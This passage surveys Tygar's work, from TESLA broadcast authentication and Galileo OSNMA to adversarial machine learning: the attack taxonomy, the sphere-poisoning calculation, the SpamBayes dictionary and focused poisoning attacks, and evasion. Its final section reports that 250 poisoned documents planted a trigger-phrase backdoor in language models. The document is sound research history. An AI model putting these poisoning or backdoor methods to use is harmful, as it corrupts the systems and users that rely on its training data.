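Tygar had meanwhile been working on broadcast authentication with two other doctoral students, Adrian Perrig and Dawn Song, and with Ran Canetti of IBM. *Efficient authentication and signing of multicast streams over lossy channels* (Perrig, Canetti and colleagues, 2000) addressed how millions of receivers could check who had sent an Internet broadcast, even if many of its packets (the small units in which networks carry data) were lost on the way.

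A message authentication code (MAC) doesn't work for broadcasts, since every receiver would hold the key and could forge messages to the others. Digital signatures avoid this problem but are slow to compute. Perrig, Song and colleagues (2005), in *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)*, estimate that cryptography with shared keys is between a thousand and a hundred thousand times more efficient than digital signatures. The sender could sign a large group of packets at once, but in a simple version of that scheme, a receiver that misses one packet can't check the rest.

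In TESLA, the sender tags a message with a MAC using a secret key, waits until receivers should have the message, and then publishes the key. Receivers store the message and check its tag when the key arrives. Anyone can then make valid tags with that key, but receivers no longer accept new messages tagged with it, so it can't be used for forgery.

Receivers still need a way to tell that a published key came from the sender. The sender prepares all the keys in advance with a one-way function F, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. For a broadcast lasting five intervals, the sender picks K5 at random and works backward, computing K4 = F(K5), K3 = F(K4), and so on down to K0. She needs to sign only K0, which she gives to every receiver at the start. When K1 arrives later, a receiver applies F to it and checks that the result is K0.

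The sender uses the keys in the reverse of the order she made them, starting with K1. An attacker who knows K1 can compute K0 but can't find K2, because that would mean inverting F. To avoid using one key for two purposes, the sender makes the tags with a second key derived from K1. Receivers can derive the same key once they know K1.

In the following example, each interval lasts one second and the sender publishes each key two intervals after using it. The network loses the third packet.

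| Interval | The packet contains | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message 1 and its tag | Stores them |
| 2 | Message 2, its tag and K0 | Stores the message and tag; already has K0 |
| 3 | Message 3, its tag and K1 | Never gets the packet |
| 4 | Message 4, its tag and K2 | Applies F to K2 twice and gets K0, so K2 is genuine; computes K1 = F(K2); checks messages 1 and 2; stores message 4 and its tag |
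| 5 | Message 5, its tag and K3 | Applies F to K3 and gets K2, so K3 is genuine; stores message 5 and its tag |
| 7 | K5 only | Applies F to K5 twice and gets K3, so K5 is genuine; computes K4 = F(K5); checks messages 4 and 5 |

TESLA can't recover the lost message 3. The same packet also contained K1, which the receiver needed to check message 1, but the receiver computed K1 from K2. However many keys are lost, the receiver can compute every earlier key from the next one that arrives. The last packet carries no message, and the sender transmits it only so that receivers can check the end of the broadcast.

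### Clocks and other costs

After interval 4 begins, an attacker may know K2 and could send a fake message 2 with a valid tag. The receiver therefore discards message 2 if the sender could already have published K2 when the message arrived. This check requires loosely synchronized clocks, meaning that the receiver must know the latest time the sender's clock could show.

To find this limit, the receiver requests the time from the sender over an authenticated connection. If the receiver's clock shows noon when it sends the request, and the sender's reply gives a time 0.3 seconds after noon, the receiver sets the limit at 0.3 seconds ahead, plus an allowance for drift. Some of the 0.3 seconds was the time the request took to travel, so this estimate is cautiously high.

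A slow network can make the receiver discard genuine messages, but it can't make the receiver accept a forgery. The receiver can accept one if its clock is wrong. For example, if an attacker secretly sets the clock back by three seconds, the fake message 2 passes the test in interval 4.

The sender also has to choose how long to wait before publishing a key. Waiting too long keeps receivers from checking messages promptly, but if she publishes too soon, messages arrive after their keys are public. Perrig and colleagues recommend dividing the longest likely round-trip time by the length of an interval, rounding up and adding one. They say Internet round trips rarely take more than half a second, which gives the two-interval delay in the example.

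Delayed checking also lets an attacker flood receivers with junk that they have to store until the key arrives. A second tag, made with a key that the whole group shares, lets receivers reject junk from outsiders but not from group members. A receiver also can't use a TESLA tag to prove to a court who sent a message, because anyone could have made the tag after the key became public. The 2000 paper included a second scheme, EMSS, for broadcasts that need signatures.

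Perrig and colleagues cite earlier work with similar ideas, including a 1997 scheme by Cheung for authenticating messages between network routers and a 1998 talk by another group, but engineers took up TESLA. Baugher and Carrara (2006), in *TESLA-SRTP*, specified how to use it with a standard protocol for secure audio and video. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (2020) gave the original TESLA paper a Test of Time Award that May, four months after Tygar's death. It was one of nine papers honored from 1995 to 2006, and Perrig and Song had also worked together on two of the others.

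### Sensors and satellites

Tygar and Perrig also adapted TESLA for tiny wireless sensors. In Perrig, Szewczyk and colleagues' *SPINS* (2001), each sensor had an 8-bit processor and 512 bytes of working memory, too little to hold the numbers needed for a digital signature. Their version, micro-TESLA, replaces TESLA's initial signature with a secret key that each sensor shares with a more powerful base station. It also publishes each authentication key once per interval instead of in every packet, because radio transmission drains the battery. An attacker who captures one sensor learns only that sensor's secret key, but can make the whole network useless by taking over the base station.

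The largest use of TESLA so far is in Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of satellite signals and the navigation data they carry, so attackers can mislead it by broadcasting false signals, known as spoofing. Galileo defends against this with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which adapts TESLA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. OSNMA requires a receiver's clock to agree with Galileo's to within 30 to 300 seconds, depending on the operating mode.

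OSNMA became operational on July 24, 2025, after a public trial that began in November 2021. The European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025) describes it as the first open authentication service for civilian users of any global navigation system. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph (a device that records driving) with OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The operators also plan to add authentication for GPS navigation data.

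OSNMA doesn't protect against jamming, and it authenticates the navigation data but not the signal's arrival time. An attacker who records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it a microsecond late adds about 300 meters to the measured distance without changing the data. A clock check with a tolerance of 30 seconds can't detect that delay, so the Commission overstates the protection when it says that receivers with OSNMA can reject replayed signals. Galileo's operators are preparing a separate service to authenticate the ranging signal itself. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* says this service will soon complement OSNMA.

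## How Tygar came to study machine learning under attack

By 2004 Tygar was also working on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. A spam filter, for instance, learns from training data made up of messages that people have already labeled as spam or legitimate. If the filter keeps learning from new mail, it can adapt when spammers change their wording. But spammers write some of that mail, so they can also influence what the filter learns.

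The students who worked with Tygar on machine learning under attack don't explain why he took up the subject. In *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) credits Tygar's mentorship for all his own success at Berkeley but doesn't say where Tygar's interest came from. (Tygar chaired Barreno's thesis committee, so Barreno is another student missing from the Mathematics Genealogy Project's list.) However, the dates of several projects suggest how Tygar came to the subject.

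### Servers, viruses and keyboards

In March 2004, Tygar and six colleagues proposed using machine learning to keep large Internet services running. Their paper, *Statistical Monitoring + Predictable Recovery = Self-* (Fox, Kıcıman and colleagues, 2004), called for software that would detect anomalies, whether caused by "natural" failures or by attacks. Tygar was not an author of the October version, *Combining Statistical Monitoring and Predictable Recovery for Self-Management* (Fox, Patterson and colleagues, 2004), and its abstract mentions common recoverable failures but not attacks. Tygar may have been the one interested in attackers, but a change in an abstract is weak evidence.

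According to the University of California Academic Senate, he co-founded Berkeley's Secure Machine Learning group the same year. His main partner was Anthony Joseph, a Berkeley computer scientist. Tygar's curriculum vitae lists a March 2004 article that he and Joseph wrote with others on DETER, a network for testing security tools. It also lists encyclopedia entries he wrote that year on spam and viruses, two problems the group soon worked on.

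The best first-hand account of the group's early research is Blaine Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). Nelson, whose adviser was Joseph, describes a detector for email viruses that he built with Joseph and three others. It checked outgoing mail for signs of an infected computer, such as a burst of messages with program files attached. One stage flagged unusual messages, and another compared them with the user's past mail and with known viruses. In tests on six viruses, the two stages together classified about 99% of messages correctly, compared with about 84% for the first stage alone.

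Nelson came to doubt the design because a virus had to fool only one of the two stages. The team had also never considered that an attacker might contaminate the training data, and Nelson says this oversight led to his first project on learning under attack. He began discussing the problem with colleagues in security, machine learning and systems. He doesn't name them, but Tygar was probably one, since Tygar co-wrote the paper that followed.

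Meanwhile, Tygar was using machine learning to attack. *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited*, which he published with Li Zhuang and Feng Zhou in November 2005, shows how to recover English text from only a ten-minute sound recording of someone typing it. The software groups keystrokes that sound alike, then uses the statistics of English to guess which group belongs to which key. It corrects the resulting text with a spelling and grammar model, and trains a better recognizer on the corrected text.

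This method recovered up to 96% of the typed characters. The trained recognizer also worked on random text, where English statistics are no help. It found 90% of random five-letter passwords in fewer than 20 guesses, out of nearly 12 million possibilities. No source connects this study to the group's work on attacking learning systems, which appeared four months later.

### Three ways to classify an attack

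Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, set out to describe every kind of attack on a learning system. Tygar and Joseph were co-authors, along with Russell Sears. Their running example was an intrusion detector, which monitors a network and labels its traffic normal or hostile. They classified attacks along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes what the system learns by influencing its training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the trained system for errors or information. For example, an intruder might send a detector traffic that teaches it to accept a break-in, or might try different break-ins until one gets through.
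- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted, such as a spam message. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless, for example by making a filter block ordinary mail until its owner turns it off.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one case or a few, such as a competitor's email to a particular customer. An indiscriminate attack can succeed with any of a broad class, such as any spam at all.

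Together, the three axes give eight kinds of attack. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrated them with a spam filter:

| Kind of attack | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Train the filter to accept one planned spam | Train it to accept any of several spams |
| Causative, availability | Train the filter to block one legitimate message | Train it to block much of the legitimate mail |
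| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam | Disguise any spam |
| Exploratory, availability | Flood one chosen inbox with unwanted replies | Flood any of several inboxes |

Suppose a spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages contain the same set of words. If the filter ignores word order and learns that the harmless one is legitimate, it will be more likely to accept the advertisement.

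The scheme is most useful for finding attacks that nobody has tried. Spammers were already disguising their messages, which is an exploratory integrity attack, and researchers had studied this in detail. Availability attacks on a filter's training had received much less attention, so the group tried one. The exploratory availability category is weaker, because flooding an inbox has little to do with learning.

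Barreno and colleagues also suggested defenses in 2006, which they described as speculative. The learner could penalize complicated rules, so that a few odd training examples have less effect. It could place the boundary between normal and hostile inputs partly at random, so that an attacker has to work harder to move it past a particular point. Defenders could also make the learner appear to accept a certain intrusion, then watch for anyone who tries it. However, a learner that resists odd examples also adapts more slowly to legitimate changes, and randomness adds errors even when nobody is attacking.

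### Dragging a sphere

The 2006 paper also calculated how hard one causative attack would be, using a model from Nelson's 2005 master's thesis. The detector in this model represents each event as a point in space. It draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training points and treats anything outside the sphere as an anomaly. It retrains periodically on all its old points plus the new ones it accepted as normal.

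An attacker wants the detector to accept a point four radii from the center, so he has to move the sphere by three radii. The detector would reject the target itself, so he adds points just inside the edge of the sphere, on the side facing the target. The average shifts toward them, the sphere moves with it, and he repeats the process at the new edge.

Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the training data. With nothing to hold the sphere back, his first point moves it a full radius. After that, each round moves it by a fraction of a radius equal to the new points' share of the total. With four rounds of retraining, the best attack is:

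| Round | Points added | Total points | Movement in radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 18 | 27 | 2/3 |

The total triples each round because a fixed number of points moves the sphere farthest when every round after the first moves it the same distance. In general, suppose the attacker has T rounds to move the sphere D radii, where 1 < D < T. Each round after the first must move it (D − 1)/(T − 1) radii, so the total must grow by a factor of (T − 1)/(T − D) in each of those rounds. The attacker therefore needs at least ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T−1) points.

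For D = 3, this gives 27 points in four rounds, 16 in five and about 9.6 in ten. As the number of rounds grows, the total approaches e², or about 7.4. The attacker can't add a fraction of a point, so the minimum is actually 11, which he can achieve in ten rounds. That is less than half the 27 he needs in four.

Honest data makes the attack much harder. If the detector starts with 1,000 honest points, the attacker needs at least 1,000 × (e³ − 1), or about 19,000, points of his own, even with unlimited time. With only four rounds, he needs 255,000. The number also grows exponentially with distance, so moving the sphere a fourth radius raises the 19,000 to about 54,000. These figures assume that no honest data arrives during the attack, which would normally pull the sphere back.

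Nelson considered this a positive result for defenders, but the protection comes from never discarding old data. A detector that has collected a million points is hard for an attacker to move, but it also adapts very slowly when honest traffic changes. If it discards old points to stay current, it loses some of that protection.

### Poisoning a spam filter

In April 2008, Tygar, Joseph, Nelson, Barreno and five others, including Benjamin Rubinstein, published an attack on SpamBayes, a real spam filter whose code was public. SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. It then combines the scores of the words in a message to label the message spam, legitimate or unsure.

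In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing a huge number of ordinary words. The user or the filter's training process marks the messages as spam, and the filter learns to associate all those words with spam. The attacker doesn't need to get anything mislabeled as legitimate, which would be harder. He might want the user to give up on the filter and see his advertisements.

The attack works because most words are rare. Suppose the training data contains 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word appears in two of the legitimate messages and none of the spam. After 101 attack messages, the word appears in about 2% of spam and 0.04% of legitimate mail. Its spam score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from near 0 to about 0.98. The score of a word that was already in thousands of messages hardly changes. But the next legitimate message will probably contain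 several rare words, even though any particular one is unlikely to appear.

The researchers tested the attack on training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Different versions used words from a spelling dictionary, lists of 25,000 and 90,000 words from the Usenet discussion groups, and, in an idealized case, every possible word. Every version made the filter unusable when the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, or 101 in total.

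The group also tested a focused attack, which tries to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker guesses words that the message will contain and sends them in spam beforehand. Barreno reports that this could block the chosen message 90% of the time. The success rate depends on how well the attacker guesses, so a stranger might not do as well.

The defense they tested, called Reject On Negative Impact, estimates how each training message affects the filter's accuracy and removes any that lower it too much. On training sets of about 1,000 messages, it caught every dictionary attack message when these made up 1% of the data. When there was no attack, it wrongly removed about 3% of the training mail. Most focused attacks still succeeded, probably because a focused attack does little damage to anything except its target, which the defender hasn't seen yet.

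It is unclear whether spammers ever used these attacks deliberately. Nelson found real emails that looked suspiciously like them, with many rare words and no sales pitch, but their senders might have had another purpose.

In 2009 the group showed that an attacker who added about 10% to the traffic while a network anomaly detector was training could raise the chance of a denial-of-service attack going undetected from 3.67% to 28%. In work on evasion from 2010 to 2012, they showed that for a broad class of classifiers, an attacker can use trial queries to find a nearly optimal way to avoid detection, usually with less work than reconstructing the whole classifier.

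### Tygar's views on learning systems

Tygar gave an invited talk on this research in 2010, and he and four colleagues expanded the talk into a paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011). They compare security to chess, in which a player needs a good strategy and must also anticipate the opponent's reply. Ordinary machine learning assumes that future data will resemble past data, and an opponent who knows this can deliberately make future data different.

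They argue that designers should assume the attacker knows the learning algorithm, just as cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the cipher. They are a little more willing to rely on secret features, the properties of the data that a system examines, but warn that attackers can often guess these or find substitutes. Keeping the training data secret is more realistic, since organizations often protect it anyway, though a spammer always knows the part of a spam filter's data that he sent.

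Assuming that an attacker knows and controls everything could lead to excessive pessimism, since such an attacker will defeat almost any learner. Huang and colleagues therefore wanted designers to work out what an attacker can really do in each application. A spammer can put any word into his messages but can't control the routing information that mail servers add. An attacker on a backbone network can add traffic but, in their model, can't delete anybody else's. They thought it unrealistic that people filtering their own mail would mislabel messages on purpose, except on webmail services, where spammers can open accounts and label messages however they like.

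The paper also added privacy to the list of security violations, because an attacker may be able to infer confidential training data from a system's answers. This extended Tygar's earlier concern with queries to private databases to attacks in which the attacker queries a trained model instead of the records.

Tygar continued to speak and write about the subject, including in a June 2014 keynote and a one-page paper, *Security Analytics in the Context of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tygar, 2016). In 2015 he expected his book with Joseph, Nelson and Rubinstein, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, to appear that year, but Cambridge University Press published it in 2019. The book largely brings together the group's own research. After an introduction to the taxonomy, it has a chapter each on the sphere model, SpamBayes, the network detector, privacy and evasion.

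By then many researchers had moved to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Richard Lippmann of MIT writes in an endorsement that the book covers newly discovered weaknesses in these systems, but no chapter is mainly about them. The acknowledgments list the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, as a funder of some of the authors, but do not specify which.

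### Earlier work and later use

In their 2006 paper, Tygar and his coauthors credited several predecessors in the study of learning under attack. The earliest theoretical work they knew of was by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, who published a journal version in 1993. Kearns and Li proved that, in general, a learner can keep its error rate below ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training data. For an error rate of 10%, the limit is about 9%. When an attacker controls 1% of the data, this result doesn't rule out an error rate of around 1%, so the damage to SpamBayes came from the filter's design.

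In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer is penalized for changing a message and the filter adapts. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed how to reverse-engineer simple classifiers through queries, and attacked spam filters by adding innocent words to messages. The Berkeley group added a single scheme covering attacks during and after training, and experiments on causative attacks that the scheme suggested.

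Other researchers adopted the scheme, but its vocabulary didn't last as well. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* cites the 2010 version for the split between causative and exploratory attacks, but uses "poisoning" for attacks on training data. Nelson co-wrote that paper, so it isn't independent evidence of the scheme's influence. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a taxonomy that also separates attacks during training from attacks on a finished system, and lists availability, integrity and privacy among the attacker's targets. It uses the terms "poisoning" and "evasion" for attacks, and adds the misuse of generative AI as another goal.

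Poisoning is now a concern for language models, which learn from huge amounts of public text. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger phrase. The attack worked on models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). Poisoning the largest model took no more documents than poisoning the smallest, even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much text.

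In the sphere model, more clean data makes the attacker's job harder. It didn't help here, probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so the model can't learn from it to treat the phrase normally. The rare words in the SpamBayes attack were vulnerable for much the same reason.
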